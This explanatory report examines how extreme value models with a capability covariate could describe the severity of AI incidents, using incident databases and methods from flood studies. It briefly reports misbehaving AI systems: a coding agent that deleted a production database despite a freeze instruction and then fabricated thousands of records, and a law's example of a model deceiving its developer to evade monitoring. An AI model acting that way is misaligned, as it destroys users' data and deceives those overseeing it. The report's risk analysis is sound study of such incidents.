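# Choosing a capability index for modelling how the severity of AI incidents changes

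## What does it mean for AI incident severity to depend on a capability index?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for rare, very large events. Hydrologists use it to estimate the flood level a river reaches about once in a century, and insurers use it to price cover for the few claims that can cost more than all the others combined. The same methods apply in principle to failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, where most incidents do little damage and a few may do a great deal. An insurer who covers such failures wants to know, for example, how likely the next serious one is to cost more than $10 million.

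The usual way to estimate the severity of future incidents is to fit a probability distribution to past losses. This works if the process that produces losses does not change over time. Statisticians call such a process stationary, and hydrologists have argued for years about when to abandon that assumption. It looks weak for AI because companies keep releasing more capable models, giving them more freedom to act and making them available to more people. A non-stationary model lets the distribution depend on a measured quantity, called a covariate. A capability index is a covariate meant to represent how capable, autonomous or widely used AI systems are. Five obvious candidates are the amount of computation used to train a model, its combined score on many benchmarks, the length of task it can complete, how far it acts without human approval, and how widely people use it.

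### Incidents, severity and frequency

Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm has to occur. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near misses as well as actual harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Union's AI Act count only events that led to harm, such as injury, damaged property or disrupted infrastructure. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can count as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody is hurt, provided the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model of severity needs the harm-only definition, because a near miss has no harm to measure.

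Severity is the amount of harm one incident causes. Money is the easiest unit to work with. Deaths come in whole numbers, and *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) handles them with a discrete version of the distribution described below. Ratings are harder to use. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 1,498 incidents rated from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. A 4 is worse than a 3, but the scale doesn't define how much worse, and the formulas of extreme value theory require that information.

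Even when measured in dollars, severity depends on where one incident stops and the next begins, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Suppose a faulty chatbot costs 2,000 customers $3,000 each. This could be counted as one incident of $6 million or as 2,000 incidents of $3,000. An analyst who studies only losses above $1 million would include it only if it is counted as one incident.

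Frequency is how many incidents occur in a given period or amount of use. The best-known figures on AI incidents are frequencies. For example, *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Counts can rise like this whether individual incidents are getting worse, getting milder or staying the same. The rise also doesn't show how often harm occurs per unit of use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count combines the true rate of harmful events with the amount of use and people's readiness to report.

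Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, finds signs that incidents per unit of use are falling while the largest losses per incident are rising. Its examples run from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to the wrongful-death suits of 2026. These are only a handful of cases, with no trend fitted to them. There is also a statistical reason for caution, but explaining it requires concepts introduced later.

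### The tail of the distribution

Extreme value models throw most of the data away on purpose. The analyst picks a high threshold, say $1 million, and keeps only the incidents above it, the threshold exceedances. What matters for each is the excess, the loss minus the threshold. The justification is a theorem from the 1970s, due to Balkema and de Haan and to Pickands. Konzen, Neves and Jonathan (2020), in *Modelling non-stationary extremes of storm severity*, set out its conditions. For a very wide class of loss distributions, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, whatever the small losses look like. This family is the generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an excess is larger than y is

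(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale parameter σ (sigma) is an amount of money and sets the typical size of an excess. The shape parameter ξ (xi) is a pure number and sets how quickly the probability falls as losses grow. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, so each additional million dollars of loss cuts the probability by the same proportion. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. For very large losses, a loss twice as large is then about a quarter as likely when ξ is 0.5 and about 42% as likely when ξ is 0.8, however large the initial loss. The variance is infinite when ξ is 0.5 or more, and the average is also infinite when ξ is 1 or more. An insurer facing a tail that heavy gains little from selling more policies because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes, one loss can dwarf those on all its other policies.

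Real losses can have values in this range. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, report a ξ between 0.8 and 1.1 for large marine liability claims, which means these claims may have no finite mean, and 0.67 for a set of 1,500 general liability claims. For operational losses, such as those banks suffer from fraud and system failure, *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.3 to 1.5. Figures for AI are closer to guesswork. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) uses a tail with positive ξ for the rare extreme failures of a warehouse robot, but relies on expert judgement for the value until incident data can correct it.

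If ξ = 0.5 and σ = $1 million, the probability that an excess is larger than $10 million is (1 + 0.5 × 10)^(−2) = 1/36, or 2.8%. If AI systems then become more dangerous, σ might double, or ξ might rise to 0.8 while σ stays at $1 million.

| | Excess above $10 million | Excess above $100 million | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 0.5, σ = $1 million | 2.8% | 0.04% | $2 million |
| ξ = 0.5, σ = $2 million | 8.2% | 0.15% | $4 million |
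| ξ = 0.8, σ = $1 million | 6.4% | 0.41% | $5 million |

At $10 million, a loss is more likely with the doubled scale σ than with the heavier tail. The two curves cross at about $18 million, and by $100 million a loss is nearly three times as likely with the heavier tail. Which parameter an index acts on therefore matters most for very large losses, the ones insurers and regulators fear most.

The same formula explains why record losses can grow without any change in σ or ξ. The largest of many draws from a heavy-tailed distribution grows roughly as the number of draws to the power ξ. With ξ = 0.5, a hundred times as many incidents will produce a largest loss about ten times as big. We should therefore expect a series of ever larger lawsuits from wider use alone. To show that severity itself has changed, an analyst has to fit the distribution to all the exceedances and check whether the parameters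 have shifted.

### Letting the scale move with the index

The simplest non-stationary version adds one equation:

log σ = a + b·x

Here x is the value of the index for a given incident, and the data determine a and b. The logarithm keeps σ positive whatever x is. Each one-unit rise in x multiplies σ by e^b, and if b is zero, the scale of losses does not depend on the index. *Modelling non-stationary flood frequency in England and Wales using physical covariates* (Faulkner, Longfield and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for the scale of annual flood peaks. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), a precedent closer to AI, links the scale, tail and frequency of cyber losses to covariates and to time.

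Most analysts with few data let only σ vary and hold ξ constant, usually because changes in ξ are hard to estimate rather than because they believe the heaviness of the tail is constant. ξ governs the far end of the curve, and only the few largest losses carry information about that part. For example, an analyst might compare incidents from weaker and stronger systems, with 50 exceedances in each group. By textbook error formulas, if σ is twice as large in the second group, the difference in log σ is about two standard errors, which the analyst would just about notice. If ξ instead rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the difference is about 0.9 of a standard error, which is too small to distinguish from noise. Samples of this size are used in practice, and Albrecher and Beirlant's figure of 0.67 rests on roughly the 50 largest of the 1,500 claims.

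Practice in other fields is similar. Faulkner and Warren (2020), in *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation*, tell English flood engineers to keep the shape parameter ξ constant because estimates of it are too poor to support a covariate. *Non-stationarities in extreme hourly precipitation over the Piave Basin, northern Italy* (2025) tried letting ξ change with the seasons, found that this improved predictions very slightly, and went back to a simpler form.

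Still, assuming a constant ξ is convenient but could be wrong. Albrecher and Beirlant describe insurance claims whose tails get heavier the longer the claims take to settle, so the shape of a loss distribution can depend on a covariate. If more capable AI raised ξ, a model with ξ fixed would account for the effect by changing σ instead. It might then fit well around $10 million, where there are data, but badly understate the chance of a $100 million loss.

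The meaning of b depends on the units of x. When x is the natural logarithm of a quantity, b is the exponent on that quantity. For training compute, the equation becomes σ = e^a × compute^b. If b is 0.3, ten times the compute roughly doubles σ, since 10^0.3 is about 2. If b is 1, σ grows in proportion to compute. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (Lu, Lee and Doss-Gollin, 2025) uses the logarithm of atmospheric carbon dioxide in the same way. A logarithm also suits a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. Measuring the time horizon in minutes instead of hours changes a but not b.

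A combined benchmark score has no natural unit, but the choice of unit doesn't affect the fitted σ for each incident. Adding 50 to every score only changes a, and doubling every score only halves b. Uneven spacing between scores does cause a problem, because the equation assumes that a ten-point gain multiplies σ by the same factor at the bottom of the scale as at the top. If an index only ranks systems, as a set of autonomy levels might, there is no guarantee that this holds. One alternative is to give each level its own σ and let all of them share one ξ. *A penalised piecewise-linear model for non-stationary extreme value analysis* (2022) describes this scheme for bins of a covariate. Five levels then need five scale parameters, where the straight line needed two, and each level needs enough severe incidents to estimate its own σ.

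The value of b depends on the threshold at which the analyst estimated it. Raising the threshold by some amount v changes σ to σ + ξv. *Nonstationary POT modelling of air pollution concentrations* (2016) uses this rule to show that if σ is log-linear at one threshold, it is generally not log-linear at another. In the worked example, σ was $1 million for the weaker systems and $2 million for the stronger. Raising the threshold by $10 million changes these scales to $6 million and $7 million. The stronger systems' scale is then only 17% larger, rather than twice as large, although nothing about the incidents has changed. Values of b from two studies with different thresholds are therefore not directly comparable.

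The missing difference shows up in the frequency of exceedances, which is the other complication. When the threshold stays fixed and the distribution shifts, the share of incidents that cross the threshold changes too. *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe* (2026) explains this for temperatures. A full model therefore has a second equation, for the rate of exceedances. If ten incidents a year pass $1 million and 2.8% of those have an excess above $10 million, a loss that large occurs about once every three and a half years. If σ doubles, it occurs about every 15 months. If the index also doubles the number of exceedances, the interval falls to about seven months, a change that an analyst who fits only the sizes would miss.

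### Whose capability?

An incident record does not include a value of the capability index x, but there are at least three ways to assign one. The frontier value is the score of the best model that existed on the day of the incident. The involved-model value is the score of the model that failed. The usage-weighted value is the average score of all models in use, weighted by each model's share of use.

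Suppose a wholesaler's AI purchasing agent places duplicate orders and loses the company $6 million. The agent runs on an old, cheap model with a time horizon of one hour. The best model available has a horizon of 16 hours, and each model accounts for half of the world's use. The involved-model value is then one hour and the frontier value is 16 hours. The usage-weighted value is four hours if we average the logarithms, as the equation for σ suggests, or eight and a half if we average the hours. Suppose also that an earlier study estimated b at 0.3, ξ at 0.5, and σ at $1 million for a one-hour system. The chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds it by more than $10 million is then 2.8% using the involved-model value, 5.4% using the four-hour usage-weighted value, and 9.9% using the frontier value.

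The involved-model, frontier and usage-weighted values reflect three hypotheses about where danger comes from. The involved-model value fits the idea that a more capable system does more damage when it goes wrong. It is the only one of the three that can differ between two incidents on the same day, so it provides some information about b that doesn't depend on the passage of time. However, it requires knowing which model failed. The frontier value needs only a date, but this should be the date of the event rather than the report. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between the two for self-driving-car incidents, long enough for the frontier to have moved. The frontier value makes most sense where the best available model shapes the harm regardless of who owns it, as when criminals adopt the newest tool. It fits the wholesaler's duplicate orders poorly. A usage-weighted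 value describes the whole population of deployed systems and suits an insurer with a broad portfolio, provided that developers disclose who uses what.

### Three tests, and the calendar

A capability index must be measurable, with a known error, for the models that appear in incident records, including old models and those whose developers disclose little. Random error in the index, x, pulls the estimate of its effect on severity, b, towards zero, so a badly measured index can hide a real effect. The index must also be comparable across developers. The fit puts every company's models on one axis, so if one company's scores run high for reasons unrelated to capability, the fit will wrongly treat its models as more capable.

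The index must also have a causal link to harm. If it rose and everything else stayed the same, incidents should become more or less severe. Lu and colleagues likewise want covariates in rainfall models to have a causal connection to extreme rain and, for projections, to have future values that climate models can credibly simulate.

The default covariate is time, which is not one of the five candidates. Faulkner and colleagues describe it as the most common choice in non-stationary flood studies, and work on AI incidents tends to use it too. The yearly counts quoted above are broken down only by date. Abraham and colleagues' more careful model tracks incident reports, amounts of use, reporting delays and media attention month by month, but includes no measure of what the systems can do.

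Calendar time passes the first two tests better than any real index could, because nearly every incident has a date and a date means the same thing at every company. It fails the third because the passing of time does not in itself make a failure worse. Faulkner and colleagues similarly point out that time has no physical influence on river flooding and only stands in for something that does.

Calendar time is a good enough stand-in for capability when describing the past, but not when forecasting. Suppose that between 2023 and 2026 σ doubled from $1 million to $2 million because time horizons grew tenfold. A model with the date as its covariate has σ doubling every three years, so it gives $4 million for 2029 whatever happens to AI. A model with the horizon as its covariate gives $2 million if progress stops in 2026, and $8 million if horizons grow another hundredfold by 2029. With ξ still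 at 0.5, the chance of an excess above $10 million is 8% if progress stops and 38% if horizons grow, but the date model gives 20% in both cases. Climate statisticians face the same problem because future emissions could be high or low. *Inference for extreme spatial temperature events in a changing climate* (2021) warns that time as the sole covariate has "severe limitations outside the range of the data", and replaces it with temperature averages that climate scientists can project under each emissions scenario. In *A safety factor approach to designing urban infrastructure for dynamic conditions*, Sharma, Lee and colleagues (2021) likewise choose physical drivers of rainfall as covariates to keep their model from extrapolating unrealistically.

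Even if a model replaces the date with a variable that sounds like a cause, that variable may correlate with severity only because both are rising. Faulkner and Warren observe that flood sizes might correlate with mobile phone ownership, since both have tended to rise over the past 20 years. An engineer could forecast phone ownership with some confidence and learn nothing about rivers. Training compute, benchmark scores and time horizons have also been rising, so any of them could fit a rising series of AI losses as well as phone ownership fits flood sizes.

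## What do incident records show about severity and its causes?

An analyst estimating b, the effect of a capability index on the scale of losses, needs the date, severity and AI system for each incident. Public records nearly always give the date, but they usually give severity as a rating instead of an amount, and they may name the company behind a system without naming the model.

### The databases and their severity scales

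Most research on AI incidents starts from the AI Incident Database. Members of the public and experts submit reports, mostly news stories, and editors review them. Abraham and colleagues counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in it in October 2025. Human annotators have rated the overall severity of only about a hundred incidents. The database lists 46 as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. The severity definitions cover harm that "nearly occurred" as well as harm that did, so an injury and a near miss can both count as moderate.

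The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate severity. It covers 1,600 incidents from the same database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. In the procedure described by Mylius (2025) in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first summarises the reports and lists the harms. In a second request, the model receives only that list and rates the incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy. Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the original articles had led the model to misclassify incidents. The tracker has since added three categories, including psychological harm. A rating of "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*.

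Mylius's spot-checks in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence is not out yet. Errors of this size matter most at the top of the scale, where there are few incidents. In the June 2026 export that *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analyses, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents are rated 1 for direct financial harm and only ten are rated 5. If three of those ten ratings were wrong, the group would shrink by 30%.

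*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is far larger, but it is the least useful of the three for studying severity. It groups 264,776 news reports, mostly Chinese and English, into 54,386 incidents. Its main label is one of the four risk classes in the EU's AI Act, which sort uses of AI by how strictly the law treats them, so a hiring tool is in the high-risk class whether it wrongs one applicant or a million. The model that assigned the classes also matched the experts' label on only 54% of test cases. The grouping tends to split incidents, and in a test with 351 known incidents it produced 476. Splitting one $6 million loss into three $2 million losses makes the tail of the distribution look thinner than it is.

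In RiskNet, the number of reports per incident has a heavy tail, with a power-law exponent of about 2.53. This exponent describes news coverage rather than severity. A fake video of a celebrity may produce a hundred articles and cost almost nothing. The exponent could still be mistaken for an estimate of severity because, if it is the exponent of the probability density, as is usual, it corresponds to a shape parameter ξ of about 0.65, close to the 0.67 that Albrecher and Beirlant found for liability claims.

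### Turning ratings into losses

A generalized Pareto model describes how far losses exceed a threshold, so fitting one to severity ratings makes the result depend on the number the analyst assigns to each level. If the threshold is a rating of 3, an incident rated 5 has an excess of 2, but that 2 has no unit. Relabelling the five levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would keep the incidents in the same order but change every excess. The fit would tend towards a negative ξ with the labels 1 to 5, because no rating can go above 5, while the same incidents could appear to have a heavy tail with the tenfold labels.

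*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* avoids this by counting the incidents at each level instead of treating the labels as numbers. It uses the counts to compute versions of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. These don't measure severity either, and the paper warns against reading a high value as greater severity. Environmental damage ranks highest on both of the paper's main indices, although the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports only one incident with direct environmental damage above negligible. The values are high because almost all incidents are at the same level of environmental damage.

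Ratings become usable if each level has boundaries in dollars or deaths. Each rating then places the loss between two amounts, and the generalized Pareto distribution gives the probability of a loss in that range. MIT FutureTech, a research group, has a related scale on which "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths or economic losses of at least $100 billion. The tracker's own top level for financial harm presumably starts much lower, since ten incidents have reached it.

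Suppose the threshold is $1 million, σ is $1 million and the severity levels change at $10 million and $100 million. If ξ is 0.5, about 96.7% of exceedances fall in the lowest range, 3.3% in the middle one and 0.04% in the highest. If ξ is 0.8, the shares are 92.8%, 6.8% and 0.4%. Among 50 exceedances, we would expect 1.7 losses above $10 million if ξ is 0.5 and 3.6 if it is 0.8. Chance could easily produce that difference. Using ranges makes the model valid, but ranges contain even less information about the shape of the tail than exact amounts do.

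If the boundaries are unknown, a regression for ordered categories can still test whether a higher index makes a rating of 4 or 5 more likely. This would show the direction of the effect, but an insurer could not use it to estimate the chance of a loss above $10 million.

Real amounts would be better, and there are three obvious kinds:

- **Dollar losses** suit the model best. They come from judgments, settlements and insurance claims, many of which are confidential or arrive years after the event.
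- **Deaths** are easier to verify, but most incidents cause none, and those that do usually cause one. A record made up of zeros and ones contains little information about a tail.
- **People affected** is a quantity the tracker's export has fields for. It treats a person who lost a refund and a person who lost a home as equal, and Sidhu and colleagues note that the number of people harmed may be hard to assess when someone files the report.

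An analyst can fit a single model using exact dollar losses where they exist and ranges for the other incidents. This seems the most sensible use of the current records.

### Severity in 75 self-driving incidents

Abraham and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether AI incidents are getting worse. They looked at 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. Of these, 33 were rated negligible and 39 minor, so 96% were in the bottom two levels. Three were rated substantial, and none received the top rating, severe.

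Abraham and colleagues gave the four levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, added up the weights for each month and fitted a straight line over time. The weighted monthly total rose (p = 0.078). If there were no trend, a slope at least this steep would appear about 8% of the time. The unweighted number of incidents per month showed no clear trend (p = 0.775). They take this difference as a hint that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact.

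The trend in the monthly totals is weak evidence about severity, because each total mixes frequency with severity, and the 57% of months with no incidents scored zero. The average weight per incident would have been a cleaner measure. The choice of weights also matters, since the three substantial incidents supply 30 of the series' 180 points. The paper dates one of them, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, to January 2023 in the severity analysis and October 2023 elsewhere. Using the October date would make the slope slightly steeper. Such details can determine whether a p-value this close to the conventional 0.05 threshold falls above or below it.

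The ratings are a bigger problem, because they come from a field for national-security impact. Two crashes in the data killed people, one involving a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 and the other an Uber test car in 2018. Neither is among the three incidents rated substantial, so both must have been rated minor or lower. Yet allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software were rated substantial. A scale based on physical harm would put the most weight on the two fatal crashes. Because both fall in the first half of the period, the upward trend could weaken or reverse. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the field seems to capture regulatory or social impact, and call for a validated severity scale.

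They also compared the incident database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123). When Cruise suspended operations in late 2023, its reported collisions fell to almost none, but incidents in the database rose because press coverage had surged.

Incidents missing from the records can bias a severity model only if they are above its threshold, because the model discards everything below it. For example, if journalists in 2020 covered only AI losses above $5 million and now cover everything above $1 million, the average recorded loss will fall even if real losses haven't changed. The model would then estimate a negative b for any index that rose over the same years.

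### What causes incidents, and which kind of AI

More incidents in the tracker involve people misusing AI than AI malfunctioning. Of the 1,498 incidents in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, 567 (38%) are in the "malicious actors" domain. The next largest domains are "system safety, failures and limitations" (314, or 21%), discrimination and toxicity (243), and misinformation (196).

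The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share that were intentional rose every year. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also grew.

The share of incidents that are malfunctions can fall even when their number stays the same. If 40 of 100 incidents one year are malfunctions, and the next year has another 40 malfunctions and 160 cases of misuse, the share drops from 40% to 20%. The ranking of incident types also depends on the source. In RiskNet, Zhang and colleagues find that lack of capability or robustness is the most common subdomain (19.8%), ahead of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18.2% combined) and fraud (11.8%).

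Findings on generative AI alone (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) agree with the tracker's. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents by hand. Most arose from the way people used the systems, and most harmed someone other than the user. Their harm codes are unsuitable for a severity model because the researchers assumed the worst where the outcome was unclear. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

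If misuse is the main source of harm, the size of a loss depends heavily on what the attacker wants and how much money the victim has. The AI system matters mainly as the tool the attacker chose.

Many reported AI incidents involve systems other than language models. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of incidents, and that making deepfake videos is the most common purpose in the full dataset. Combined benchmark scores and time horizons measure how well language models answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. If someone used a cloned voice to trick an accountant into transferring $5 million, neither index would have a value for the system that made the voice. The same is true of self-driving cars and face recognition, so language-model indices probably fail to cover well over half of incidents.

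An analyst could assign the frontier language model's score to these incidents, but for a voice generator that score would indicate little more than the date. Leaving the incidents out reduces the sample. With 25 exceedances in each group instead of 50, the doubling of σ in the earlier example would be 1.4 standard errors instead of about two, and the analyst would probably miss it.

Even for language models, the involved-model value is rarely easy to find from the records. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* lists tracker fields that include the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the year, but not the model. RiskNet extracts the names of AI systems from news reports, but "ChatGPT" in a story could mean any of the models OpenAI has offered under that name. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many records identify the model precisely. Official reports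 may eventually be more specific. Sidhu and colleagues describe a draft European Commission template under which reports would include the specific product and its software version. The OECD's framework puts more emphasis on how people were using the system.

For now, the practical substitute is to infer the model from the developer and the date, assuming it was the company's main model. This assumption can cause large errors. A company may offer a cheap model with a one-hour time horizon alongside an expensive one with an eight-hour horizon. If b is 0.3, choosing the wrong one changes the expected σ by a factor of almost 1.9.

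### How capability could change severity

Suppose the records were complete. It still wouldn't be obvious whether b should be positive or negative.

There are several reasons to expect a positive b. People give better systems larger jobs, so more can go wrong in one failure. A chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence, but a coding agent can destroy data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the example of the software company Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database after its user had told it to freeze all changes. People also give trusted systems more authority. A purchasing agent with a $1,000 spending limit can't lose $6 million on one order, but it could if its owner raised the limit to $10 million after a year of good performance, even if its capability hadn't changed.

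Successful models also reach more users. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so a single defect could affect thousands of businesses at once. This may change ξ more than σ, since most defects would stay local and a few would spread almost everywhere.

Capable systems may also make mistakes that take longer to find, because their errors look more plausible and people stop checking a system that is usually right. Replit's agent made its error harder to spot by inventing about 4,000 records. A billing error of $10,000 a day costs $70,000 if someone finds it after a week and $900,000 if it takes 90 days. Automated monitoring only partly helps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

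Finally, a more capable model is more useful to attackers, and their attacks don't require the model to make an error. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic initially released it only to selected users.

On the other hand, better systems may notice a mistake early enough to limit the damage, which could make b negative. They also make fewer mistakes, but this can raise or lower the average loss, depending on which mistakes disappear.

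Suppose a hypothetical system causes 90 routine failures a year at $2 million each and ten complex ones at $20 million each. The total is $380 million and the average is $3.8 million. Its successor eliminates 80 of the routine failures but only one of the complex ones, so the total falls to $200 million while the average rises to about $10.5 million. A severity model would show that incidents had become much worse, even though total losses had fallen. If the successor had mainly eliminated the complex failures, the average would have fallen too.

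An analyst should therefore estimate the sign of b from the data instead of forcing it to be positive. The sign may also differ between misuse and malfunction, so a model that pools the two could give a b near zero because a rise in one cancels a fall in the other.

### Is the upper bound of severity rising?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* claims that the largest losses from AI incidents are rising. Its first example is from 2022, when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that a court made the airline honour. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was suing Google over false claims in its AI search feature, which had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The latest cases are suits over wrongful death and the unauthorised practice of law. The paper also cites experiments in which AI capabilities improved faster than reliability.

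Wider use can't explain a jump this big. A refund on an airline ticket might be worth $1,000, and $10 million is 10,000 times as much. The largest loss grows roughly as the number of incidents to the power ξ, so producing that jump through more incidents alone would require 100 million times as many if ξ is 0.5, or 100,000 times as many if ξ is 0.8. The report's index of incidents only about doubles each year.

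It is much more likely that the Air Canada refund was never close to the largest loss of its time than that severity rose enormously. The case became famous because of who was liable, not the amount. If all AI systems count, the Uber crash had already killed someone in 2018. Limiting the series to agents built on large language models, the report's main subject, would exclude the crash, but the series would then start at almost the same time as the products. Nearly any new product will have small losses at first and larger ones once people rely on it for something important.

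The amounts aren't comparable either. A court ordered Air Canada's payment, Wolf River's amount is a claim, and the figure for the wrongful-death suits is a forecast that each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. The report bases this forecast partly on the defendants' wealth and the victims' youth, which affect the size of a settlement but are unrelated to the model's capability.

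Broader counts give the claim some support. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. The yearly totals quoted earlier rose by 56% over the same period, so serious incidents may have grown as a share of the total. But the same page reports a growing proportion of malicious use among these incidents, and a deepfake scam can easily score in several categories. The change could therefore come from a different mix of incidents, without any type becoming more severe.

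The claim is plausible, but testing it properly requires a record of every loss above a fixed amount, including losses that were never reported in the news, with the date of each event and the sum paid. Insurers have some of this information in their claims files, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* urges them to pool it in a shared database.

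## What have flood and rainfall studies learned about choosing covariates?

Engineers size dams, drains and sea walls using the estimated probability of rare floods, which they have traditionally assumed stays the same over time. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, argued that climate change had made this an unsafe default assumption. A long record of past floods describes future ones if rivers "fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability", but a changing climate shifts that range. The assumption matters because, by their estimate, the world spends over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, and planners expect the structures to last for decades.

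### From dates to physical causes

Some hydrologists thought it was too early to abandon stationarity. *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* questioned whether stationarity was dead or had only become less important. Koutsoyiannis (2011), in *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty*, objected that we can call a process non-stationary only if we know, in deterministic terms, how its statistics will change. Such long-term predictions are difficult or impossible. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* adds that very long records contain local trends everywhere, but these trends don't continue in one direction. An analyst with 40 years of data may therefore mistake part of a slow fluctuation for a permanent rise.

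Milly and colleagues replied in *On critiques of "Stationarity is dead"* (2015) that many useful non-stationary models split a record into a deterministic part that contains the change and a stationary random part. The equation log σ = a + b·x makes the same split for AI losses. If ξ is constant, dividing each excess by its own σ gives values from one fixed distribution, so the index x has to account for all the change. The critics reject the assumption that a trend over time will continue, and a physical covariate avoids that assumption only if scientists can predict the covariate.

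In their study of extreme rainfall on the western Gulf Coast of the United States, Lu and colleagues chose the global concentration of carbon dioxide as their covariate. They wanted one that met the two conditions mentioned earlier, a causal link to extreme rain and credible projections. Earlier studies of the region had used temperature or an index of El Niño, which are closer to the weather that produces the rain. Carbon dioxide is further back in the causal chain, but it rises smoothly and isn't affected by natural swings or volcanic eruptions, so it isolates the effect of human-caused warming. However, it can't explain why one year was wetter than the next.

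For projections, Faulkner and colleagues add the stricter requirement that the covariates give a complete causal account of the change. Annual rainfall doesn't, because a warmer climate can also change storm tracks, the intensity of downpours and the amount of water that evaporates from the soil. The years 2000 and 2050 could then have equal rainfall but different flood risks. AI has the same problem if companies raise their agents' spending limits while the agents' time horizons grow. An eight-hour system in 2029 might cause larger losses than an eight-hour system did in 2026, and a model that includes only the time horizon wouldn't account for this.

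### Comparisons of covariates

López and Francés (2013), in *Non-stationary flood frequency analysis in continental Spanish rivers*, compared flood models that use the date with ones that use physical covariates. They took the largest daily flow of each year from 1950 to 2007 at 20 river gauges, 12 of which had dams upstream. For each gauge they fitted a model with constant parameters, one whose parameters varied with time, and one whose parameters depended on winter climate and reservoirs. They started with four climate indices, including the North Atlantic Oscillation, which describes pressure patterns that steer storms towards Europe. Because the four were strongly correlated, they combined them into two indices that kept 93% of the variation. The first index helped to explain the level of floods at 18 of the 20 gauges.

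They then refitted the models at two gauges using only the data up to 1990, and predicted the floods of 1991 to 2007. Floods had been getting smaller before 1990. The time model continued that decline and predicted floods that were too small, while the model with physical covariates did better. But that model used the actual climate and reservoir values for 1991 to 2007, which an engineer in 1990 would not have had. López and Francés acknowledge that not all of the climate indices have long-term predictions. By Lu and colleagues' conditions, these covariates are good for explaining past floods but poor for projecting future ones.

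Covariates that fluctuate also make the results awkward to use. At one gauge in the Duero basin, the flood with a 1% chance of occurring in a given year was 1,899 cubic metres per second under the conditions of 1968 and 223 under those of 1988. The constant model gave 989. Engineers can't redesign a bridge each time the estimate changes, and Faulkner and colleagues think this may be one reason practitioners rarely use such models. In a survey covering seven countries, they found that only practitioners in Switzerland had used non-stationary flood methods before 2020.

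Their solution is to average the probability of a flood over all the values the covariate might take, weighted by how likely each value is. An insurer could do the same with a capability index. In the earlier forecast for 2029, the chance of an excess above $10 million was 8% if AI progress stopped and 38% if time horizons grew another hundredfold. An insurer who thought these two scenarios equally likely would use the average, 23%.

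Faulkner and colleagues applied their method to 375 gauges in England and Wales, with a median record of 48 years. For each gauge, they considered 88 candidate models, built from the date and seven measures of rainfall and atmospheric pressure. They first removed the linear trend from each physical covariate, so that only the date could account for a steady rise or fall in floods. They chose between models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

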